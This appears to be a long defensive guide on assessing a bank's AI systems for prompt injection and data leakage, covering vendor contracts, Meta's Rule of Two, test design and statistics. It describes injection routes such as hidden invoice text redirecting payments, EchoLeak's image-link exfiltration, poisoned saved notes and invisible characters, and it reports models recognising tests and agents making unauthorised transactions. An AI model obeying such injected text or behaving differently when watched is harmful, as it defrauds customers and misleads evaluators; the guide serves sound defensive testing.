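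Vendors cannot make that repair for a customer who combines tools from different suppliers. A tool that lets an assistant read the bank's customer files may be harmless until someone in another department connects the assistant to incoming email, so the assessor has to apply the test to the whole set of connected tools.

The three-condition test covers only data theft. B can send the bank's money to a fraudster without disclosing anything, so it would still be dangerous if the bank cut off its access to all private records. Willison made the same criticism of his test in November 2025, when he welcomed a broader one from Meta.

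Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state (alter something outside the conversation, such as a payment queue) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the firm must have another reliable way to validate them. Willison (2025) noted in *New prompt injection papers* that adding changes of state covers the harms that his own test left out.

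B has all three properties. The bank could remove one in three ways, based on Meta's example of an assistant that manages an inbox. It could let B read invoices only from trusted senders, though a fraudster who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would still get through. It could cut B off from supplier records and the live payment system, but B would then have little to do. Or it could have a person validate each action, which is the most practical choice if the approval screen shows the account number and B can no longer change supplier records unsupervised. Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it, so having an approval step does not prove that it works.

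The limit applies to a session, meaning one continuous run with one accumulated prompt. Starting a new session clears the prompt but not what the agent saved. If B writes a note in a supplier's file on Monday and reads it on Tuesday, text injected on Monday can still influence Tuesday's payment. An assessor should count such notes as untrustworthy input.

Willison, posting as simonw in *New prompt injection papers*, a forum thread about his article, soon objected that the diagram of Meta's rule marked untrustworthy input combined with changes of state as safe. An agent that reads public comments and posts replies from a bank's social media account has no private data, yet an injected comment could make it announce that the bank had run out of cash. A co-author of the rule accepted the point and said they had relabelled the diagram, because the rule describes a minimum. Meta also excludes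 from the rule less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer, and ordinary problems such as an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions.

Failing either test is a good reason to examine a system closely, but passing one is weak evidence of safety. Neither test gives any information about C, where the danger is data leakage.

### Separate questions for data leakage

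The data leakage attacks need three questions of their own.

#### Did customer records go into training?

Checks on whether a model was trained on customer records should cover fine-tuning and any use of chat logs or staff corrections, as well as the original training. If no customer records were used, training-data extraction and membership inference cannot reveal anything about the bank's customers. Model inversion can still work on someone whose record the model never saw, so a bank that buys a credit model trained on other lenders' loans should assess it for inversion.

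Vendors often cannot describe everything that went into the language model their product uses, so "unknown" is an acceptable answer if it is true. The assessor shouldn't record it as "no".

#### Who can query the model?

Six brokerages can query C, but each may have dozens of employees who share one login. The entry should therefore record how many people can use it, whether the bank can tell them apart, and how many queries each can send. It should also include indirect users, such as a software company that connects the brokers' systems to the bank's.

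#### How detailed are the outputs?

A model that returns "refer to underwriter" reveals much less per query than one that returns a probability to four decimal places. Exact figures make it easier for an attacker to tell which guess at someone's income reproduces a known score. The assessor should check both the brokers' screen and the data feed behind it. If the screen shows C's score as a whole number but the feed carries four decimals, the bank is wrong to believe that it returns only rounded scores.

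Lenders can't always reduce the detail in their models' outputs, because US law requires them to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. Those reasons reveal something about how the model used the applicant's information, so the lender should list them as an output.

### Systems the firm buys

Firms must still assess the systems they buy. Section 500.11 of New York's regulation requires written policies for securing the systems and information that vendors can access. Inside Privacy's *NYDFS publishes industry guidance on managing cyber risks* summarises the rules as due diligence, contractual requirements and periodic assessments. NYDFS explained them in an October 2025 letter, *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers*, which added no new duties. The letter covers AI suppliers, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *NYDFS clarifies expectations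 for third-party cybersecurity risk management* (2025).

A vendor counts as a third-party service provider under Part 500 if its service gives it access to nonpublic information. B's vendor meets this test even if it handles only business invoices, because an invoice from a sole trader contains a person's name and account number.

FINRA notes that brokers' duty to oversee service providers under Regulation S-P includes due diligence and monitoring. In the EU, a financial firm that uses a technology vendor remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations under DORA. The firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and include certain minimum terms in them. If the service supports a critical or important function, those terms include rights to inspect and audit the vendor.

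In September 2026, US bank regulators proposed looser guidance on vendors to replace the 2023 version, which expects a bank to keep an inventory of all its third-party relationships. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the regulators would describe an inventory as something that "may be useful" and would let banks omit relationships of limited risk, such as those for clerical tasks. Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do in regulated activities.

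That exception could create a gap for AI. A clerical product, such as a transcription service or scheduling program, may become one of the bank's more exposed systems once its supplier adds a language model that reads staff email. Whatever the final guidance permits, a bank should keep a vendor on the list if its product passes outsiders' text to a model or holds customer information.

#### AI features in software the firm already has

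New AI features can escape due diligence because the bank can receive them without making a new purchase. A supplier might add an assistant to the bank's email program in a routine update and turn it on by default. The assistant would immediately meet all three of Willison's conditions, since it would read messages from strangers, have access to private correspondence and be able to send replies.

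The bank can ask each existing supplier which AI features it has added since the last review, what they can read and do, and whether an administrator can turn them off. It should also check the settings itself, since the supplier's account manager may not know the answers. A contract term requiring notice before a new feature goes live is even better, because an annual review could miss the feature for eleven months.

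#### Vendors' own vendors

A fourth party is a vendor's vendor. FINRA advises brokers to understand these relationships and to seek contract terms that give them visibility into them. The company that sold A to the bank may send each prompt to a separate company that developed the language model, and that developer may run the model on a third company's computers. Customers' balances would then pass through three companies, although the bank signed a contract with only one.

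The bank needs to know which of them keeps the prompts, for how long, and whether it may train on them. It also needs to know how it would learn of a model change. If the developer replaces the model and tells only A's vendor, the bank will keep relying on tests of a model it no longer uses.

#### Evidence to request

Orrick's *NYDFS outlines risks and trends with third-party service providers* (2025) reports that the New York Department of Financial Services had seen firms outsource critical cybersecurity compliance obligations without proper oversight and verification. A vendor's general security certificate is useful evidence about passwords, backups and staff access, but it may not cover whether instructions hidden in an invoice can make the vendor's AI system redirect a payment.

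For prompt injection, the bank should ask the vendor for a diagram of what enters the prompt, a list of the product's tools and permissions, and the results of recent tests. A useful test report includes the version tested, the attacker's goal, how many attempts succeeded, and whether the testers designed their attacks for this product or ran a fixed list. Attack success rates published by the model's developer can't replace such a report, since the developer did not test the model with the vendor's tools.

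Vendors may offer a filter to solve the problem. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", which he considers a failing grade in web security. Missing one attack in twenty is a poor result because an attacker can easily send B twenty versions of an invoice.

To assess leakage, the bank should ask for a written description of the training data, an explanation of any use of the bank's own records, and an example of everything the system returns to a query. Small firms will find much of this harder to get. FINRA warns them that a vendor's protocols may differ from those on the firm's own systems, and that the risk grows if the external system can access internal ones. A small broker with time for only one question should probably ask what the product can access.

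#### Contract terms

Alston & Bird describe the New York letter as covering a vendor relationship from selection through contracting and monitoring to termination. The contract matters most for prompt injection and model inversion because the bank may have no other right to test the product or learn what happened in an attack.

A testing clause should allow the bank to attack the product in an agreed environment, since many vendors' standard terms prohibit this. It should also entitle the bank to the vendor's own test results and to notice before the model changes, so that the bank can retest.

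New York's letter suggests that firms consider whether a vendor may use their data to train AI models. A ban on training with "customer data" may be too narrow, because the vendor could regard chat transcripts, corrections by staff and usage logs as its own. The contract should name each of these in the ban and extend it to the vendor's own suppliers. It should also require the vendor to delete the data when the contract ends, although deletion will not undo training already done.

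Many contracts require a vendor to report a "breach" or "unauthorised access". A successful injection may be neither, since nobody has broken in. Contracts could instead use Part 500's broader definition of a cybersecurity event, which covers misuse. Section 500.11 already requires firms to address notice of such events in their vendor guidelines. Regulation S-P also requires brokers to ensure that service providers report unauthorised access to a customer information system within 72 hours of learning of it.

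#### When a vendor refuses

Large vendors often refuse to change their terms, and some can't share information that belongs to the company that built the model. Morrison Foerster reports that the proposed federal guidance would let a bank decide that other factors offset these limitations. For example, the bank could run its own tests from outside or use the results of a consortium of banks that assess the same vendor.

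Whatever the bank relies on to offset a missing fact has to address that fact. A vendor's long record and sound finances, for example, do not show whether it trains on customers' chats. If A's vendor won't say, the bank could remove names and account numbers before the text leaves its systems, so that the answer matters less. If B's vendor refuses all testing, the bank could deny B access to the payment system and have clerks enter the payments.

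Until the vendor answers, the bank should assess the system as though the answer were unfavourable. A manager who decides to use the system anyway should sign a record of what the bank asked, what the vendor refused and why the remaining risk is acceptable. If a system has access to payments, as B does, it may be better not to buy it.

### Tools that staff use without approval

FINRA warns that "shadow IT", security teams' term for systems that staff adopt without permission, creates security gaps. The opinion article in American Banker asks whether banks have an auditable inventory that includes browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools outside the corporate network. Its author argues that governance requires evidence that people follow a policy against unapproved tools, not just the policy itself.

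An analyst who pastes a loan file into a consumer chatbot gives customer information to a company that has no contract with the bank and may train its models on that information. A browser extension that summarises web pages may be able to read any page the employee opens, including those in the bank's internal systems, and a hostile page could contain instructions aimed at the extension.

No single search will find all of these tools. Network records show which AI services staff contact from the office, device management software can list browser extensions, and expense claims reveal subscriptions. None of these sources would reveal an analyst who photographs a screen with a personal phone. Asking staff what they use, and promising not to punish honest answers, may uncover more and shows which approved tools the bank has failed to provide.

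### Customers' own AI agents

By October 2026 banks also had customers' personal AI agents to list, which neither the banks nor their vendors operated. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed an Axios report that major US banks were detecting unauthorised activity by these agents. In many cases the customers had given the agent their username and password.

Citigroup does not allow outside AI agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still grant certain data-sharing services limited, read-only access. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments agents authorise. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective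 tools are ready. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that other banks have begun to ban the agents in their terms of service.

The banks also have a financial motive for these restrictions, because agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The banks' alarm is therefore poor evidence of how often agents have caused harm. The technical concern is still sound, because a customer's agent reads web pages and email that the bank cannot check.

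At the invented bank, an attack could travel in either direction between A and a customer's agent. A hostile web page could manipulate the agent, which would then send queries to A from a properly signed-in session. Each request would look like an ordinary customer asking for a balance. In the other direction, the message in a penny payment could pass through A's answer into the customer's agent, which may have more access than A, for example to the customer's email or accounts at other banks.

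A ban in the terms of service does not prevent this access, since an agent with the customer's password can look much like the customer. Read-only access prevents the agent from making a payment through that connection, but the agent can still read the balance and send it elsewhere. The bank should therefore list "agents acting for customers" among those who can query A, even if it prohibits them. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework likewise includes outside agents that interact through bank channels among the matters a bank's resilience planning may address.

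### Sorting the systems into tiers

A bank cannot test every system equally, so it needs to sort them. The OCC suggests that classification may depend on the potential consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how far the system acts in a person's place) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, which the OCC illustrates by comparing a simple agent that can start transactions with a sophisticated drafting aid. A bank that sorted by sophistication would spend its testing budget on the drafting aid and neglect the agent.

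Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, how wide the permissions are and what other systems depend on the result. Reversibility matters for B because a fraudster will usually move the money quickly, and for A because the bank can't take back a balance once someone has seen it.

Oversight has two common forms. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. B's clerk is formally in the loop, but the approval screen doesn't show account numbers, so the clerk cannot catch the most likely fraud. The bank should give little credit for oversight that would miss the failure in question.

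The OCC's factors mainly concern the consequences of a failure. They do not show whether an outsider can cause one, so the tracing comes first. Since the framework does not bind banks, the bank can adapt it and apply the same factors to C.

The bank sorts its AI systems into its own three tiers. It tests a top-tier system before launch and after every material change, with attacks designed for that system. It tests a middle-tier system at least once a year and after material changes. For the bottom tier, such as a forecasting model that only one analyst can use, a written explanation is enough unless something changes. The tiers determine how much testing a system gets, while its final risk rating also depends on the test results and the controls.

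| | A, customer-service assistant | B, invoice agent | C, credit-default model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Vendor's product on another company's language model; version unconfirmed | Vendor's agent; contract requires notice of model changes | Bank's own model; version dated at each retraining |
| Training data | General text; vendor has not said whether it trains on the bank's chats | No bank data, according to the contract | Past loan files |
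| Retrieved sources | Signed-in customer's account records | Invoices and supplier records | None |
| Outsiders whose words can enter | Customers, and anyone who sends them a payment | Anyone who can email an invoice | None while inputs are numbers and fixed categories |
| Tools and permissions | Read-only account lookup | Drafting payments, changing supplier records, emailing suppliers | None |
| Who can query it | Signed-in customers and agents using their passwords | Nobody directly, but senders of invoices influence it | Staff at six brokerages, some with shared logins |
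| Where outputs go | Chat window that displays outside links; vendor's logs | Payment queue, supplier records, outgoing email | Brokers' screens, and a data feed with four decimal places |
| Willison's three conditions | All met, because of the links | All met | Not applicable |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Has all three properties, without human approval | Has all three properties; a clerk approves payments but not changes to records | Not applicable |
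| Leakage questions | Training use unknown; many users; detailed text | No bank data in training | Customer records in training; outside users; detailed scores |
| Tier | Top until the bank removes outside links, then middle | Top | Middle |
| Tests | Requests for another customer's records; instructions in payment references; data leaving through links; training-data extraction if the vendor trains on chats | Instructions hidden in invoices from new and known suppliers; attempts to change an account on file; whether the clerk notices a false account | Inference of a borrower's income from repeated queries; membership inference; whether monitoring detects the queries |

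## Testing systems for prompt injection

Testing can find prompt injection attacks that work against a system built on a language model, but it cannot prove that the system is safe from all such attacks. It can also estimate an upper limit on how often attacks of a particular kind succeed, though only roughly, because of how these models process text.

### Why instructions and data mix

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model processes the whole sequence and predicts the answer one token at a time. For System B, the sequence contains the bank's standing instructions, the supplier's record and the text of the invoice. Developers put markers between these parts and train their models to favour the operator's instructions over anything elsewhere that looks like an instruction. But the markers are tokens too, and the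 preference is only a tendency learned from examples.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains what this means for security staff in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart. A reviewer can read the code and establish that the program is protected by confirming that every query has this form. A reviewer can't do the same for B, because its model receives commands and data in one sequence. Filters, special training and labels around untrusted text can make an attack harder, but David C thinks they may never stop prompt injection the way parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

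David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older security term for a privileged program that a less privileged person tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". The assessor can therefore define the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. For B, this means assuming that anyone who can email it an invoice might draft payments and edit supplier records.

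Suppose a supplier's record gives an account number ending in 4471, and an invoice for $8,400 arrives with a hidden line that gives a different account number and a reason for using it. The model drafts the payment as a short structured request with a payee, an amount and an account number. The text it is working from now contains two possible account numbers. The bank's instruction to use the account on file makes the genuine number likely, but the hidden line raises the probability of the other one. If the model writes the other number, the payment software receives a correctly formed request that doesn't show which passage the number came from.

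Most applications choose each token partly at random, so a prompt injection hidden in an invoice can fail on one attempt and work on the next. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the system resists it, and a tester has to repeat it.

### What researchers and developers have measured

The early evidence showed that attacks were possible but did not show how often they worked. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that text hidden in a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open, try to get personal details from that user. The models they used are long obsolete, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest.

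EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, exposed the same weakness in a product that companies were using on their own documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the instructions made it put confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the text out of the company. The employee did not have to click on anything, as Cross (2026) also notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

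The attack relied on gaps in a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links and a restriction on where the browser could load images from. A team that tested only the filter, or only the model, would not have found the whole route. System A also needs an end-to-end test because its chat window displays outside links.

#### Benchmarks and competitions

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent simulated tools in four settings (office work, a chat workspace, travel booking and banking). It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, each of which pairs a task with an attacker's goal. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker who controls some of the bill's text tries to make the agent send money to a different account. This is very close to the threat to B. AgentDojo records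 how often the agent completes its tasks with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. In the original paper, attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents.

Public competitions expose systems to more inventive attacks than benchmarks do. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran one where participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. That average understates the risk, because most of the agents committed most of the forbidden acts within 10 to 100 attempts.

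A smaller public challenge had the opposite result. Participants emailed an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and Willison reported that nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. The agent had a short list of rules against acting on the contents of emails, but Willison also credited developers' efforts to train their models against injection. Even so, he would not recommend deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. B comes close to being such a system because it drafts payments.

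#### Tests built for finance

*FinVault* (2026) is a benchmark for financial agents. Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote an attack for each weakness they had chosen, with a criterion for success. Language models then produced variants in other styles and for other products. The bank could build its own attack collection in much the same way. But only two of the benchmark's eight techniques are prompt injection. Four are forms of jailbreaking, such as role play, and the other two are impersonating someone in authority and appealing to the agent's apparent sympathy. A FinVault score quoted by a vendor therefore mostly measures how an agent handles persuasion by users, which matters more for A than for B.

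*FinHarness* (2026) used the benchmark to compare safety layers around an agent. It ran 107 attacks and 107 harmless cases across 31 scenarios, including mortgages, insurance and supply-chain finance. Including as many harmless cases as attacks is useful because a safety layer that blocks everything would do well on the attacks alone. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the study ran each case only once, with randomness turned off. This setup is reasonable for comparing safety layers, but it gives little idea of how often a current agent would fail.

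#### Developers' own figures

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from internal and external tests. For the internal tests, OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained to find injections. For the external tests, Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives comparable detail, separating results by type of application, number of attempts and safeguards.

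| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's internal indirect tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's internal indirect tests | Average per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal indirect tests | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
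| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | Successes in 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Single attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |

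GPT-6 Astra's two results differ by a factor of 40, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either. Part of the gap comes from counting attempts differently, since a 0.21% chance of success per attempt would grow to about 3% over 15 independent attempts. The rest probably comes from differences in the attacks and settings. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions, and its tests covered coding, computer use and other tools.

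The Claude Opus 4.6 results suggest that resistance to injection depends largely on the surrounding application and should not be treated as a fixed property of a model. The model withstood every attack in the coding environment and 6,000 emails in the public challenge, but in a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded more than one time in six.

None of these figures measures a bank's chance of losing money. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about OpenAI's percentages, which measure successful attempts in OpenAI's own test environments. They do not account for how many attackers will try, what the vendor's product lets the model do, or whether a clerk will stop the payment.

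The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Even models with similar names can differ. Cross gives GPT-6 Sol's resistance to indirect attacks as 97.13%, so it failed about 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra, assuming OpenAI used the same tests for both. If B's vendor sends simple invoices to one model and difficult ones to another, the bank needs results for both models.

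### Designing the bank's own test

The bank should test a copy of the system that has the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filters as the live one. Drafts should go into a dummy payment queue, emails should stay inside the test environment, and the supplier records should be fictitious. If the bank bought the product from a vendor, the testers also need the vendor's written permission.

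#### Forbidden outcomes

Before anyone writes an attack, the bank should write down the results that would count as a failure. For B these might be:

- a draft payment to any account except the one the bank has verified for that supplier
- a change to a supplier's bank details
- an email that gives bank or supplier information to an outsider
- a draft payment for more than the supplier is owed.

For A, they would include showing another customer's record, sending a balance out through a link or image, and telling a customer to call a number that came from a payment reference.

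Each test outcome has to be something the tester can check in the bank's payment queue, supplier records or outgoing mail, because the system's replies can be misleading. The system might write that it ignored a suspicious instruction but draft a false payment anyway, or it might produce an odd reply but do nothing harmful.

Defining failure by outcome also settles what belongs in the test. A false invoice might contain no hidden text, only a notice that the supplier has changed banks. Fraudsters sent such notices to human clerks long before language models existed, and people may disagree about whether one counts as prompt injection when B obeys it. The test should include it because the fraudster gets the money whatever the attack is called.

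#### The whole application

Besides its model, B has a program that turns invoices into text, a supplier database, a payment connection and an approval screen, and each of these can help or hinder an attack. For example, a check in the payment software might reject any account not on file, even if the invoice has misled the model.

Written instructions also change what an agent does. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in 7.4% when it also had a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it. A test that omitted the bank's own instructions to B could therefore greatly overstate or understate the risk.

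OpenAI designed those tests to measure unintended actions, not resistance to an attacker. They show that an agent can make a forbidden payment when nobody has attacked it. The bank should therefore test clean invoices as well as hostile ones. If B pays the wrong account on 1% of clean invoices, a 1% rate on hostile invoices is no evidence of injection.

Testers should also record how far each attack got. In a test of B, the model might draft 12 false payments, the payment software might reject 5 of them, and a clerk might approve 2 of the remaining 7. Two false payments would have left the bank, and the other ten would show how much the bank depends on the payment software and the clerk.

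#### Every entry path

The tester uses the trace of each system to list the places where an outsider's words can enter. B's list would include the visible text of the invoice, hidden text, scanned images, file names, the email itself and suppliers' replies to B's questions. It would also include anything B saves and reads later. To test that path, the tester sends a message that only plants a note in a supplier's record, then sends an ordinary invoice the next day and checks whether the note affects the payment.

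*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes attacks that use invisible characters, lookalike letters from different alphabets, and marks that change the direction of text. A person still reads the sentence as normal, but a filter may no longer recognise it. Whether these characters reach B's model depends on the text converter, which is another reason to send the attack by email rather than paste it into a prompt.

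For A, testers should use typed messages, payment references and the names senders give themselves. They should also try requests from a customer's own AI agent, which may send far more messages than a person would.

#### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed collection of attacks lets the bank compare two versions of a system, or the same system before and after a repair. It is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and changes the attack in response to how the system behaves.

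Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, reported tests on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using tasks from AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack the testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. An assessor who saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated the agent's security.

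For the adaptive part, the bank might give two experienced testers a week with B, its documentation and its logs. They could vary an instruction's position in the invoice, its apparent author, the reason given for it and its language. An automated attacker can then produce many variations on the attempts that come closest to working. The report should state how long the testers had and what they knew, because finding no successful attacks in an afternoon is much weaker evidence of security than finding none in a month.

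#### Repetition and ordinary work

Since the model's choices are partly random, the testers should run each attack several times. Unless they are testing saved notes, they should also start each run with a fresh copy of the supplier records so that one attack does not affect the next.

B could reach a perfect security score by refusing every invoice, so the test also has to measure ordinary work. Under AgentDojo's approach, which suits B well, the bank would record the share of clean invoices that B processes correctly and the share of hostile invoices for which it still drafts the right payment to the genuine supplier. If a new filter stops every attack but sends a third of clean invoices to a clerk, the accounts department may soon start bypassing it.

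#### Retesting

The result applies only to the version the bank tested. The bank can run the fixed collection of tests automatically after every change, including small ones such as a new text converter. After a larger change, such as a new model or a new ability to take actions, the adaptive testers should test the system again.

After a bank fixes a weakness, it should rerun the attack that exposed it and then try new attacks with the same aim. A system that now blocks the malicious invoice used in the first test may still be fooled by one with different wording.

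### What a clean result means

Suppose the bank sends B 300 hostile invoices and none succeeds. Let *p* be the true chance that one attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* ≈ 0.99%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on *p*. A true rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound.

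B faces attackers all year, so even a 1% success rate per attack can make an eventual success likely. If 200 hostile invoices arrive, the chance that every one fails is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

That 87% is close to the worst case consistent with the test result, not a forecast. If the true rate were 0.1%, the yearly chance would be about 18%, and 300 clean trials are too few to distinguish the two rates. To bring the worst case down to 5% a year, the bank would need about 11,700 clean trials. The model usage may be affordable, since the 6,000 attempts in the public email challenge cost only $500, but writing thousands of substantially different attacks is much harder.

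#### When the trials are not independent

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, which they seldom are in injection tests. The testers might have reached 300 trials by sending ten invoices 30 times each. If each invoice either always or never works against B, the repetitions add nothing and the bank has only ten trials. The 95% upper bound is then about 26%, not 1%. The problem is worst when randomness is turned off, because repeated runs are then nearly identical.

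The Claude Opus 4.6 figures show this effect. If every attempt in the graphical interface had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded within 20 attempts about 98% of the time. The actual figure, even after 200 attempts, was 78.6%. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so the average success rate per attempt is a poor guide to either kind.

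The bank can reduce this problem by using many different attacks and repeating each a few times. The report should give both numbers, for example "100 attacks, three runs each", and a cautious reader should calculate the upper bound from the 100 attacks rather than the 300 runs.

#### When the attacker adapts

A statistical bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but fraudsters do not choose at random from the bank's collection. They can study the vendor's product, buy access to it if the vendor sells to the public, and practise until they find an attack that works. They may then send it to every bank that uses the product. The 200 attempts in a year are not independent either, because once one attack works, many later attempts can succeed too.

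Attackers who have to practise on the bank's live system leave traces. David C therefore suggests logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. The test can also record whether the security team noticed the testers.

The bank should therefore report "no successes in 300 trials of these attacks" and give the upper bound with its assumptions. "Less than 1% likely to be compromised" would be a different claim, which these trials don't support.

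### How tests mislead

#### Old attacks

Developers train their models against known attacks, so a collection of them that was difficult last year may be easy now. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an early version of GPT-Red found a new kind of direct injection that imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra drops two of the company's older tests because recent models pass nearly everything in them.

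This is real progress, and a bank with an old model should take it as a reason to upgrade. But a vendor that repeats the same test every year will report better results even if new attacks work as well as ever. The assessor should ask when the testers last added to their collection of attacks, and whether any attack in it still works against any current model. If none does, a clean result is very weak evidence that the system can resist new attacks.

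#### Averages

An average can hide one weak path. Suppose the bank's 300 attempts on B had produced these results instead:

| Entry path | Attempts | Forbidden outcomes | Success rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible invoice text | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Hidden invoice text | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Body of the email | 80 | 0 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Saved notes in supplier records | 20 | 6 | 30% | 51% |
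| All paths | 300 | 6 | 2% | 3.9% |

A manager who saw only the last row might accept the risk, even though an attacker who learned about the saved notes would ignore the other paths and succeed about three times in ten. The testers also made the fewest attempts on the weakest path, which lowered the average. If they had made the same number of attempts on each path, the average would have been 7.5%.

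The same problem can arise with a developer's headline. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research institute Simula, is more critical. It says that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and that the card gave this finding little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Both statements can be true, because a model can lead on one benchmark and get worse on other tests. For B, the bank should look for results on agents that read documents and use tools, even if the summary gives a different number.

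#### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

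These findings come from audits of the models' general behaviour, not from injection tests, so they don't show that 43% of injection results are worthless. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how much awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction. The danger for the bank is that B might be more careful with an invoice that looks like part of a test than with a real one.

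Testers can at least avoid making it obvious that B is being tested. A supplier called "Test Vendor 1" that bills exactly $1,000,000 is a strong hint, as is an inbox where every invoice contains an attack. The bank could adapt last year's invoices, change the names and account numbers, and mix a few attacks into a normal day's work. It could then put the same attacks in obviously artificial invoices and compare the results. If B resists noticeably more attacks in the artificial set, the bank should rely on the results from the realistic set, though even those may be too favourable.

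## Testing models for leakage of customer data

To test a model for data leakage, an assessor needs records that were used to train it and similar records that were not. If an attack works better on the training records, the model has retained something about particular customers, but if it works equally well on both sets, the attacker is learning about people in general. The bank can set up this comparison for System C by holding several thousand loan files out of the next retraining. The test is harder with a vendor's model, because the bank may not know which records were used to train it.

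### When a test is unnecessary

If nobody used customer records to train or fine-tune a model, the bank can skip the tests for membership inference and training-data extraction. System B qualifies if its contract is accurate, but System A qualifies only if its vendor confirms that it does not train on the bank's chats.

The bank should decide separately whether to test for model inversion, because the attack can also expose information about people whose records were not used to train the model. The bank can skip this test if no one outside a small trusted group sees the model's outputs.

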